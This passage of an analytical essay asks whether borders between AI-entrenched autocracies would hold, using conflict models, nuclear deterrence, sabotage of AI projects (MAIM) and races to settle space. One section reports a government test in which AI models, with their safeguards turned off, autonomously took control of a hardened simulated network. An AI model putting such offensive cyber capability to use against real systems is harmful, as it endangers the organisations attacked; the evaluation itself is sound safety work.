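Levine and Modica (2022), in *Survival of the Weakest*, add politics inside each society. "Extractive" societies are ones where military elites have the upper hand and take a large share from commercial elites. "Inclusive" societies are ones where commercial elites have the upper hand and give up less. Two societies of either type may coexist, or one may occupy the other. Wars and revolts are rare, so the model spends most of its time in whichever arrangement is hardest to leave. Only three arrangements can play this part:

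- an extractive hegemony
- a balance of power between extractive societies
- a balance of power between inclusive societies

Weak outsiders lead to extractive hegemony whatever the weapons, while strong outsiders lead to a balance of power in which military technology determines whether inclusive societies can survive. If walls can hold off an army with little effort from the defenders, the balance is between extractive societies. Once cannon can knock the walls down, defence takes more effort. A commercial elite with a lot to lose is willing to make that effort, so inclusive societies can survive.

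The important point for entrenched autocracies is that, in this model, a hegemony can end only if the occupied society revolts. Outsiders make a revolt more likely to succeed, but they never start a war themselves.

### If the beaten cannot return

The following argument is inferred from these models and does not appear in the original papers. Suppose that several entrenched autocracies divide the whole Earth, so no outside power can rescue the losing side as England once did. Suppose also that AI police and soldiers make revolt hopeless, as an entrenched autocracy intends. The lack of an outside power makes a balance of power easier to upset, and conquest becomes irreversible because revolt was the only way out of hegemony.

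The second change matters more over long periods. Suppose a balance of power has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of collapsing into hegemony, and a hegemony has a 1 in 250 chance each year of breaking up. Over the long run, the world is under one ruler about a fifth of the time, and an observer would call balance the normal state. If hegemonies never broke up, conquest would be no easier, but the first hegemony would be permanent, and the chance of the balance surviving 10,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000.

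The step about outsiders is open to challenge. With three regimes, one might be across an ocean and act as the outsider, as England did. But the ocean would have to protect that regime without stopping it from attacking the others, and whether it did would depend on technology. Levine and Modica note that the Channel did not keep out Julius Caesar, and protected England well only after ships and navies had improved. A regime that could strike the other two from beyond their reach would be an excellent outsider, but it would also be well placed to conquer them. In the same paper, Europeans after about 1500 are strong outsiders to the rest of the world, and they used that position to build empires. Settlements far out in space might one day be outsiders to the Earth, if the regimes on Earth allowed anyone independent to go there.

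A more serious objection is that the inference depends on the yearly chance of conquest staying fixed. If that chance kept shrinking, a partition might last forever, for the same reason that a single regime can reach lock-in escape velocity. Automation could make regimes harder to conquer as well as harder to overthrow. The argument shows only that a partition with a steady risk of conquest, however small, is temporary.

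*Conflict Initiation Function Shapes the Evolution of Persistent Outcomes in Group Conflict* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Marcos-Prieto, 2024) seems at first to suggest that rival regimes could avoid fighting until one is left. It models who starts wars separately from who wins them. Groups hold units of a resource and occasionally attack one another. The long-run result is hegemony if the stronger group in a pair is more likely to attack, and an equal division if the weaker group is. If strength makes no difference to who attacks, no distribution is favoured over any other in the long run. Surprisingly, the odds of victory hardly affect the long-run result, only how quickly it is reached.

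Weak regimes might attack more often than strong ones because they have less to lose or because they envy the strong. Strong regimes might attack more often because they expect to win, think their superiority entitles them to expand, or have leaders who would benefit at home from a foreign war. An entrenched autocrat has little need of foreign wars to stay in power, which removes the last of these reasons.

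But the result depends on an assumption that entrenched autocracy would undermine. In the model, an attacker always has some chance of winning something, even if it has no resources and its target has all of them. Bilancini and colleagues defend this by imagining a conquered population that rises up and takes back some land. If a group with nothing could never recover, each elimination would be final. The equal division might last a very long time when the weak start most of the wars, but bad luck would eventually wipe out one group after another. The model would therefore end in hegemony whether or not the weak start most of the wars.

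*War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) models any number of countries that bargain without mistakes and with full information about one another. Their military strength varies partly by chance and partly with how much they choose to consume. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and soon spreads to all of them. This weakens the case that immortal rulers would be peaceful because they have so much future to protect, since a ruler who expects to live for a million years has good reason to be patient.

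Krainin and Wiseman find that equal military strength, which also helps in *The Strategy of Conquest*, favours peace among less patient countries. So does a mechanism that keeps existing inequalities as they are. Changing the number of countries has no consistent effect, so a world of five autocracies need not be more or less warlike than a world of two. Bilancini's team allow war to begin for reasons that nobody calculated, while Krainin and Wiseman derive it from countries' calculations. In both models, though, war depends on how rivals respond to differences in strength. A partition would be much safer if those differences stopped changing.

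### Has one power usually won?

Long periods of hegemony are common in the historical record. Levine and Modica (2013), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, count the years in which a single state ruled a whole region:

| Region | Period | Share of time under one state |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2,234 years from 221 BC | 72% |
| Egypt | 1,617 years from 2686 BC | 87% |
| Persia | 1,201 years from 550 BC | 84% |

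Rome also ruled the Mediterranean for 422 years before its permanent division. The two main exceptions are India and post-Roman Europe, and both faced substantial outside powers. Scandinavia had about 5 per cent of the population of continental Europe, and England about 8 per cent. Central Asia, from which armies repeatedly invaded India, had about 5 per cent of India's population. Mongolia, by contrast, had less than half a per cent of China's. These comparisons fit the theory, but they also show that a small outside force may be enough to keep a continent divided.

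Levine and Modica test the idea more carefully in their 2022 paper. They divide the history of India, China and Europe, from around 200 BC to the early modern period, into 15 region-periods. They classify each by the strength of its outsiders, the quality of its fortifications and whether it was a hegemony or a balance of power. The model predicts the right arrangement in 14 of the 15. All four periods with weak outsiders were hegemonies, and ten of the eleven with strong outsiders were balances of power. The exception, and the model's one failure, is China under the Sui and Tang dynasties, which was a hegemony.

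That is an impressive fit, but the evidence is weaker than the score makes it look. There are only 15 cases, and the researchers who proposed the theory coded them. They estimated the strength of outsiders from ancient population figures, and could find no studies of Mongolia's population before modern times. When they recode the two most doubtful cases against their theory, the score falls to 12 out of 15. They also say that the model stops applying in the 16th century, when Europe's global empires changed the conditions it describes.

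The data also don't show that hegemony is the normal state of the world. Only 5 of the 15 periods were hegemonies, covering about 20 of the table's 57 centuries. Levine and Modica write that their data contradict the idea that a balance of power is typical, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that two thirds of the periods in the table are balances. The results differ from the 2013 figures mostly because of the choice of regions. Egypt and Persia are left out, and ten of the cases now come from India and Europe, which had been the exceptions.

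International relations scholars have long debated whether states naturally combine to stop any one of them from dominating. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) covers more than the familiar modern cases, and Levine and Modica cite its evidence from much earlier periods as a decisive rejection of the claim that a balance of power is typical. Such a finding means that entrenched autocracies could not count on a balance forming by itself, but it does not show that rivals normally fight until one is left.

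History supports a conditional claim better than either of these. Where outsiders were weak, one state tended to take over its region but did not keep it. The longest hegemony among the 15 periods, China from the Yuan dynasty to the middle of the Qing, lasted under six centuries and included two changes of dynasty. Every conqueror in the data ruled people who could still revolt, so the record provides some evidence about how easily power concentrates but almost none about how long it would stay concentrated if nobody could revolt.

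### Growing past a rival

A regime might also win without a war, by growing until its rivals are too small to matter. MacAskill holds that a small lead in AI could become a decisive one. In Forethought's growth equation, larger economies grow faster. Under this equation, if two countries do not trade with or copy each other, the leader's percentage lead grows in proportion to its own output. A leader that starts 10 per cent ahead will be twice its rival's size after growing tenfold, and 11 times its size after growing a hundredfold. A leader that starts 1 per cent ahead must grow a hundredfold to become twice its rival's size.

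Whether a small lead becomes decisive therefore depends on how much growth is still to come. If an automated economy could expand a thousandfold before it ran out of energy, materials or new ideas, a 10 per cent lead would become overwhelming. If the limit came after a threefold expansion, the leader would finish only 30 per cent ahead, and both regimes would still be great powers.

If the laggard can copy everything the leader does, but always a year late, the gap between their economies depends on how fast the leader grows. If the leader doubles every ten years, its economy is about 7 per cent larger than the laggard's, which hardly matters. If it doubles every year, its economy is twice as large, and if it doubles every month, 4,096 times as large. The best reason to take MacAskill's worry seriously is that fast growth can turn an ordinary delay into an enormous difference in power.

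The same calculation also supports lasting multipolarity. No economy can double every month for long. When the leader's growth slows, a laggard that is still one year behind starts to catch up, and when growth stops, the two are equal again. The leader must therefore use its advantage while it lasts to conquer the laggard, stop the copying for good, or take control of resources the laggard would need to catch up, such as most of the material within reach in space. A laggard that survives this period may remain a great power indefinitely.

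The danger of the window depends on γ. Suppose the leader has grown to six times its rival's size. With γ at 2, it would win a war 97 per cent of the time and could expect to gain from fighting. With γ at 0.5, it would win only 71 per cent of the time and would be risking 6 to gain 1, so it does better to wait. Meanwhile, the smaller regime has more and more reason to gamble on a war before it falls further behind.

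A very large lead can make conquest less attractive to the leader. A regime 51 times as large as its last rival would increase its holdings by only 2 per cent if it conquered it. A war that destroyed more than about 2 per cent of their combined holdings would leave it poorer, even if victory were certain. A ruler who cared only about resources might therefore leave the rival alone or dictate terms to it. A ruler who feared what the rival might invent, or who was unwilling to share the world, would still want to conquer it, and the rival's survival would depend on how much harm it could still do.

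## When borders between entrenched regimes would hold

A partition is permanent only if every regime's rulers always expect attacking the others to be unprofitable. If three regimes share the world, each has two possible victims, so there are six possible attacks. Suppose military technology passes through twenty eras, and in each era each possible attack has a 99 per cent chance of staying unprofitable, independently of the others. The chance that no ruler ever has a reason to attack is then 0.99 to the power of 120, or about 30 per cent. With two regimes it is about 67 per cent.

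The number of eras also matters, because a steady risk of conquest in each era eventually ends any partition. If invention stopped after the twentieth era, a partition that had lasted until then would face no further surprises from new inventions.

An attack may not be worthwhile because it would fail (defence) or because the victim would do too much damage in return (deterrence). A country may have one without the other. For instance, no country today could stop a large nuclear attack, but several could retaliate. The inventions that would undermine defence also differ from those that would undermine deterrence.

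### Defence dominance

Defence dominance means that holding territory or resources is much cheaper than seizing them. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera suggests two ways to measure the balance between offence and defence. One is the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with similar resources, and the other is the resource advantage the aggressor would need for a given chance of success. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, use a version of the second, comparing what the attacker must spend to take territory with what the defender has spent on its forces. Van Evera adds that conquering is almost never easier than defending. Some defensive advantage is therefore normal, and a partition would hold only if that advantage were large enough to prevent conquest.

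How large depends on how unequal the regimes are. The conquest models gave each side a chance of winning that depended on its resources and on γ, the weight of a material advantage. Suppose that each unit of the defender's resources counts as *d* units because it is fighting at home. If war destroys nothing and the winner takes everything, a ruler with resources *x* who cares only about resources gains nothing by attacking a ruler with *y* as long as

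*d* ≥ (*x*/*y*)^((γ − 1)/γ)

With γ at 2, a border holds only if the defensive advantage, *d*, is at least the square root of the ratio between the two regimes' sizes. To deter a regime three times the size of its neighbour, *d* must be about 1.7. It must be about 3.2 if the regime is ten times the size, and 10 if it is a hundred times the size. A defensive advantage that had protected a border for centuries could therefore fail because one side had outgrown the other, even without new weapons.

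Partition could also be miserable if neither attack nor defence has a large advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because small armies can then keep the peace. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be quick and small. States do worst in between, where they need huge armies to deter each other and the wars that still break out are large.

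MacAskill, writing for Forethought, argues that defence dominance could last forever if it still held at technological maturity. A strong defensive advantage would let even weak regimes keep what they have, and by then nobody could invent a way around it.

MacAskill concedes that the historical record looks bad. Castles and trenches favoured the defender until new methods of attack overcame them. These examples come from a time when invention was still going on, so they don't refute the argument, but they show how hard the first part of the condition is to meet, because defence must stay dominant all the way to maturity as well as at the end. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. That would shorten each dangerous period, but it would also give a regime less time to copy or counter a rival's new weapon.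 And no ruler could be certain that the last important weapon had already been invented, so rulers might still fear new weapons after invention had ended.

### When both sides build more

The balance between attack and defence can also change when both sides have more of the same weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, examine how it changes as attacker and defender increase their investments together. They distinguish this from the better-known effects of new forms of conflict and of new technology within an existing form. Technological maturity would end those two sources of change, but the regimes could keep building weapons as long as their economies grew.

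Their simplest model concerns software. A system has *N* flaws that nobody has yet found. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds and repairs *D*, also at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so, as long as neither side has found them all, the expected number is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If there are ten flaws and both sides put in the same effort, the attacker's position improves at first and then collapses:

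| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | Flaws the attacker can expect to use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

If the attacker and the defender have each found only a few flaws, they have probably found different ones, but once both have found nearly all of them, the attacker knows of almost none that the defender has missed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions, where the attacker can choose where to strike but the defender must guard the whole border. In their example, the border has ten possible points of attack, only one unit of troops can usefully fit at each, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If each side has one unit in total, the attacker sends all of it to one point and gets the equivalent of 0.8 units across. With two units each, it gets 1.2 across, and with four each, 0.8 again.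 Once each side has five units or more, nothing gets through, because the defender is strong enough at every point. France's Maginot Line illustrates the lower part of this range, where the defender is too weak to hold every point. It did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army went round it.

Missile defence probably works differently. In a model that Garfinkel and Dafoe take from the military literature, an attacker fires *A* missiles at a warship, the defender fires *D* interceptors, spread evenly among them, and each interceptor has a probability *P* of hitting its target. If every missile that gets past would hit the ship, the expected number of hits is

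*A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

Suppose *P*, the chance that an interceptor stops its missile, is 90 per cent, and the defender fires one interceptor at each missile. On average, one missile gets through if the attacker fires ten, ten get through if it fires 100, and 100 get through if it fires 1,000. The defender would be safe if its interceptors could fill the air densely enough to block every path, but they would start getting in one another's way. Drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate, and each attack several enemies in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, though far from certain, that very large swarms would eventually favour the defender.

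Entrenched autocracies would have automated factories and could build on a scale no army has yet reached. Their land borders and software might then be well past the point beyond which further investment by both sides favours the defender, which would make partition more likely. Their cities, however, would become more exposed to missiles as arsenals grew. The models also assume that both sides invest in proportion and that no new software flaws appear during the search for existing ones, but a regime that kept updating its systems would keep adding flaws.

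### Star systems and the race to claim them

MacAskill's main example of lasting defence dominance is the settlement of space. If a regime that controls a star system can easily defend it against any attacker, whoever gets each system first can keep it. Owners might later trade or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. If systems were initially allocated by finders keepers, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would hold nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Allocating systems according to a principle could also go wrong if the principle were bad.

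This might happen soon after an explosion in AI capabilities. MacAskill estimates that within minutes or hours the Sun gives off enough energy to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each craft could carry an AI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival.

The claim that defence would win a war over a star system is untested, but it has some physical plausibility. An invader would arrive after a journey of years with only what it could carry, while the defender would have a whole star's energy and perhaps centuries of preparation. But help for the defender would also take years to arrive, and an empire could gather forces from many systems to attack one. If the attackers brought a thousand times the defender's resources, by the formula above, with γ at 2, each unit of defence would have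 to be worth about 32 units of attack. A regime that kept expanding would also have a longer and longer frontier to cover, making it harder to reach the saturation that protects the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models.

Capturing a star system is also harder than wrecking it, because an invading force has to slow down when it arrives, whereas an object meant only to destroy could strike at nearly the speed of light. If systems turned out to be impossible to capture but easy to wreck, borders could still last, but they would depend on neighbours' fear of retaliation rather than on defence dominance.

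The regimes would first have to share one planet. While the race for space was being decided, their capitals, factories and launch sites would all be within range of one another's missiles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts races to grab resources beyond Earth among the great challenges that AI will bring. If two regimes both send craft at nearly the speed of light, the one that launches a year earlier reaches every star about a year earlier, and the other never catches up. If whoever reaches resources first keeps them, a small lead could decide who gets almost everything.

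The permanence that would keep peace between star systems thus gives rulers a reason to fight on Earth over the first allocation. Suppose a ruler expects to get 1 per cent of the available star systems by waiting, and has a one in ten chance of getting half of them by attacking before the rival's launch. A ruler who cared only about the expected number of systems would attack, because attacking gives an expected 5 per cent. If later conquest could correct a bad start, losing the race would matter less. Rulers would also have less reason to fight if they had agreed on shares beforehand, or if they already had more than they could want. Even a small share might be enough for some rulers, since one hundredth of the Milky Way contains more than a billion stars.

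### Nuclear deterrence

A regime that relies on deterrence remains open to attack but threatens to retaliate. In the best-known form, mutual assured destruction, two states each have nuclear weapons that would survive the other's first strike, and the near certainty of devastating retaliation deters both from launching a large attack (Pimpale, 2026, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*). Military planners have long considered the alternative, a "counterforce" strike that destroys the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. For decades, no nuclear power has been able to count on such a strike succeeding, but Pimpale warns that a large lead in AI could change this.

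The attacker would have to find the weapons, and missile submarines are the hardest to find. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and concludes that none of them poses a meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are safe today. Sanchez finds a real but gradual improvement only in AI that helps analysts pick out a submarine's sound from the background noise. Stefanick (2025) goes further and expects the means of protecting submarines to improve faster than the means of hunting them, because a navy can use the same technologies to guard its own fleet. Stefanick therefore thinks submarines will probably remain a reliable way to retaliate for the next 20 years and beyond.

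Both assessments are reassuring about the period in which entrenched autocracies might first appear, but they barely address a partition that has to last thousands of years, or sensors that automated scientists might design. Because the oceans have a fixed size, a regime that could build machines almost without limit might eventually fill them with detectors. Its rival could deploy decoys, and nobody knows whether the detectors or the decoys would win.

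Missile defence would have to be extremely good to break deterrence by itself. Suppose a regime has 1,000 warheads, its enemy can fire two interceptors at each, and every interceptor works 90 per cent of the time. On average ten warheads still get through, which would be enough to destroy ten cities. Now suppose the enemy first finds and destroys 95 per cent of the arsenal. Only 50 warheads are left, half a warhead gets through on average, and the most likely result is that none does. The two technologies are therefore much more dangerous together than either is alone. (The calculation assumes that interceptors fail independently. A single flaw shared by all of them could let the whole surviving force through, and a cautious attacker would worry about that.)

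AI might also stop the order to retaliate from getting through. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed this possibility and improved missile defence in an 80,000 Hours interview with Luisa Rodriguez. They think AI could greatly increase nuclear danger even if deterrence survives, by setting off arms races, encouraging riskier deployments and leaving leaders very little time to respond. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, even though AI systems are known for sounding confident when they are wrong. Unless such risks kept shrinking, a mistaken nuclear war would become almost certain over a long enough period.

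Deterrence also depends on what the ruler is afraid to lose. A nuclear war would have threatened Cold War leaders' lives, families and cities. An entrenched autocrat with distant backup copies of its mind, and an army and a workforce that factories could rebuild, might accept a nuclear exchange that would have horrified Khrushchev or Kennedy. The precautions that protect a regime from accidents and assassins therefore also make it harder to deter. Deterrence could still work if the retaliating side aimed at factories, power plants and computing centres instead of cities.

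Nuclear deterrence may protect a regime's existence more reliably than its exact borders. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* lists recent attacks on countries with nuclear weapons. Ukraine has struck deep inside Russia, including at targets connected with Russia's nuclear forces. Iran has fired missiles and drones at cities in Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, attacked far across each other's borders in May 2025. None of these attacks led to nuclear war or came close to ending a nuclear-armed state. Two entrenched regimes could fight in the same way for a long time and both survive.

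### Sabotage as a substitute

If a large lead in AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, states might try to stop anyone from getting that far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. They might begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Each state knows that the others would do this, so none makes such a bid.

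*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) stresses that MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction, despite the similar name. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disable an AI project before it succeeds. The saboteurs therefore don't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the victim doesn't need to know who they were. The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible now because advanced AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply of the best chips is easy to interrupt.

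Critics doubt that states would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the plan's designers acknowledge. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that agreed inspections could make earlier warning signs visible. Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop, because it would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that presses on must spend heavily to protect its project, which slows it down and reveals its intentions.

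That reply works only while AI projects are hard to protect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if large AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the arrangement would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. An entrenched autocracy would have a strong reason to refuse, because it would govern through AI, and foreigners who could disable its data centres could weaken its control over its own population.

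Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that is easier to verify. It might stop one state from dominating the others while autocracies are becoming entrenched, and so make a partition more likely. It would also operate during an AI race, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts will raise the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait turns into a war.

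Recent tests suggest that AI is already becoming good at this kind of attack. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute had given the network strong protections and had not planted a way in. The AI models had to gain administrative control of the part of the network used for research. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not cut short by a technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. The models worked without human help, testing hypotheses about the network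 and building their own tools.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and one of Windows' security features was also off. Automated protection was running, but no human or AI defenders were watching for intruders. A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. Real networks are also larger than the simulated one and rely more on cloud services. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But the centre also said the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones.

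In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the test increased the attacker's investment while the defender's stayed fixed. It therefore gives good evidence that attacks are becoming easier, but almost none about the balance between attack and defense once defenders use the same models to find and repair their own flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automation to help attackers first and defenders later, and the results fit the first part of that pattern.

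Cyber operations also affect the two kinds of deterrence differently. If attackers keep their advantage, regimes can keep sabotaging one another's AI projects, but their nuclear command systems may become less reliable. The test provides little direct evidence about those systems, which are much better isolated than a simulated company's. If defenders eventually gain the advantage, retaliation becomes more certain and sabotage stops working. A partition that depended on sabotage early on would then need something else to sustain it, most likely strong defences or a secure nuclear force.

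### Borders since 1945

Modern borders have been much more stable than the conquest models would suggest. Since the Second World War, very few states have disappeared through conquest. The clearest case is South Vietnam, which fell to the North in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a US-led coalition drove its army out early the next year. The political scientist Mark Zacher, in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), attributed the decline of conquest to a growing belief among governments that nobody should change borders by force.

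Dan Altman (2020) later examined a fuller set of cases in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm*. Attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to seize parts of them remained far more common than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945, aggressors often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area, preferably one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and hoped the victim would not think it worth a war. Altman concludes that governments hold back mainly because they fear war, and less because they object to moving borders as such.

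If that is right, the restraint could survive in a world of autocracies, because autocrats also have reason to fear a large war. Small seizures would probably continue too. Each might be too minor to justify retaliation, and the same regimes could remain in power while the border between them shifted back and forth. But in Levine and Modica's model, each province a society captures makes the next easier to take, and a long series of small seizures could then end in hegemony even if no single one seemed worth resisting.

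Russia's war on Ukraine includes both a quick conquest and a failed one. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea with very little fighting. In 2022 it tried to take Kyiv and failed, then declared the annexation of four more Ukrainian regions, none of which it fully controlled. By 2025 it held about a fifth of the country, after an enormous loss of life. The war shows that a large autocracy may still attempt a major conquest, and that a ruler can badly misjudge whether an attack is worthwhile. A partition therefore has to survive rulers' misjudgments as well as their accurate calculations. But Ukraine, though much smaller than Russia, kept most of its territory with a great deal of weaponry and money from abroad.

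Entrenched autocracies would have only other autocracies as neighbours, and such pairs may be less warlike than pairs of one democracy and one autocracy. Mark Peceny, Caroline Beer and Shannon Sanchez-Terry examined this in *Dictatorial Peace?* (2002) by sorting autocracies into personal, military and single-party regimes. They found that no two personal dictatorships and no two military regimes had fought a war against each other since 1945, but they did not find a peace among dictatorships as robust as the one among democracies. Many autocracies of other or mixed kinds have fought each other. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978, China invaded Vietnam in 1979, and Iraq and Iran fought from 1980 to 1988.

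An absence of wars is weak evidence that regimes are peaceful towards each other when wars are rare anyway. Suppose a typical pair of countries has a one in 10,000 chance of going to war each year. If researchers observed such pairs for a total of 5,000 years, they would find no wars about 61 per cent of the time, even if nothing about the regimes made them peaceful. Many dictatorships have also been so poor or far apart that they could hardly have fought one another.

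Research on individual dictators gives reason to doubt that such borders would hold. Jessica Weeks, in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), found that autocratic leaders who answer to a group of civilian elites are about as cautious as democratic ones, because those elites can remove a leader who starts a foolish war. Leaders who face no such group start more conflicts. An entrenched autocrat, with machines in place of ministers and generals, would face no such group. AI advisers might correct some of the ruler's errors, but only if the ruler had built them to disagree and was willing to listen.

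It is also unclear how far the norm against conquest depends on democracies. The United States led the coalition that freed Kuwait, and democracies have supplied most of Ukraine's foreign weapons. But Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Syria, none of them democracies, also sent troops against Iraq. In 1964 the members of the Organisation of African Unity, most of which were not democracies, pledged to respect the borders they had inherited from colonial rule. They did so largely out of self-interest, since almost all of them had a border that a neighbour might dispute. Entrenched autocracies could support a similar rule for the same reason.

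A similar agreement among entrenched regimes would have much less to support it. Dozens of governments agreed to those borders, and an aggressor had to consider how all the others might react, as well as the great powers outside the region. In a partition among three regimes, an aggressor would need to worry about only one bystander, which might prefer a share of the victim's territory. In a partition between two, there would be no bystander, and the border would depend entirely on what the two regimes could do to each other.

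## Whether autocrats would merge or settle by agreement

Two regimes that could badly damage each other have an obvious reason to negotiate. A war would end in some division of the world, even if one side got all of it. The rulers could agree on a division beforehand and keep whatever the fighting would have destroyed. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this the central puzzle about war. An explanation of war between rational rulers must show why they missed a settlement that both would have preferred, not just why one of them found fighting attractive.

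### The bargaining range

Suppose regimes A and B dispute control of a world worth 1, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. If A would win with a probability of 0.6, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Both would do better than war under any agreement that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68, since B would then get more than 0.32. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width, 0.2, equals the amount the war would destroy.

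The conquest models leave out agreements because their rulers can only attack or stay at peace. Where those models predict that a strong regime will attack a weak one, both might do better if the weak one handed over some territory instead.

Rulers may still fail to agree on a division within the range because they disagree about who would win. If A and B each put their own chance at 0.7, each will insist on at least 0.56, and they can't both have it. They could in principle settle the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to bluff. Before war broke out in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Fearon explains that it could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians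 would not have believed a boast and a detailed explanation would have given away the plan.

AI gives rulers more to hide. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, points out that satellites can count tanks and help estimate a data centre's capacity, but it is far harder to tell from afar which algorithms are running inside. Spies would help, but they would be hard to recruit in an entrenched autocracy staffed by loyal machines.

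The range can also vanish if the rulers like to gamble. Fearon assumes that a ruler would prefer half the prize for certain to an even chance of all or nothing, and names Hitler as a possible exception. Suppose A and B both value a share of the world at the square of its size, so that half the world is worth only a quarter as much to them as the whole. A will then accept no less than 0.62 of the world and B no less than 0.51, which together exceed the whole. If only A values shares this way, the two minimum demands add up to 0.94 and a deal is still possible.

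### When power is about to shift

Now suppose both sides agree on the odds and know that A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9. After that, A could expect 0.72 from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, so B could keep at most 0.28. B can expect 0.32 from fighting now, so it attacks unless A can bind itself to leave B at least that much later.

A would benefit from a binding promise never to take more than 0.6. B would then keep 0.4 and have no reason to fight, and A would do better than the 0.48 it can expect from a war today. But once A is stronger, nothing will force it to keep the promise. This is a commitment problem, and the war it causes is a preventive war. On Fearon's account, B attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects an invasion. Neither side has misread the other, and neither needs to be especially greedy.

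A could try paying in advance. If it gave B the whole world for the year before the shift, B would accept as long as it gave each year less than about 94 per cent of the weight of the year before. A ruler who expects to live for a million years would probably refuse, since one good year is poor compensation for a permanent loss. Fearon's own model has the same feature. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, *c* is B's one-off cost of war, and δ is the weight a ruler gives each period relative to the one before, B attacks when

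δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero, and B will fight over almost any expected decline, because a patient ruler gives little weight to damage it can repair in a few decades. Immortality would therefore make autocrats worse at this kind of bargain. Krainin and Wiseman also found that patience makes war more likely, and Fearon's model gives one reason why.

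Surprise attacks create a similar difficulty. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings often help people cooperate because a cheat can expect punishment next time, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish his killer. In the example above, where war destroys a fifth of the world, no division is safe if a side's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when the other side does. Fearon doubts that rulers have often faced such an extreme case. Even in July 1914, when leaders apparently held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, they didn't reason this way. A smaller advantage still narrows the range of safe divisions and leaves less room for error.

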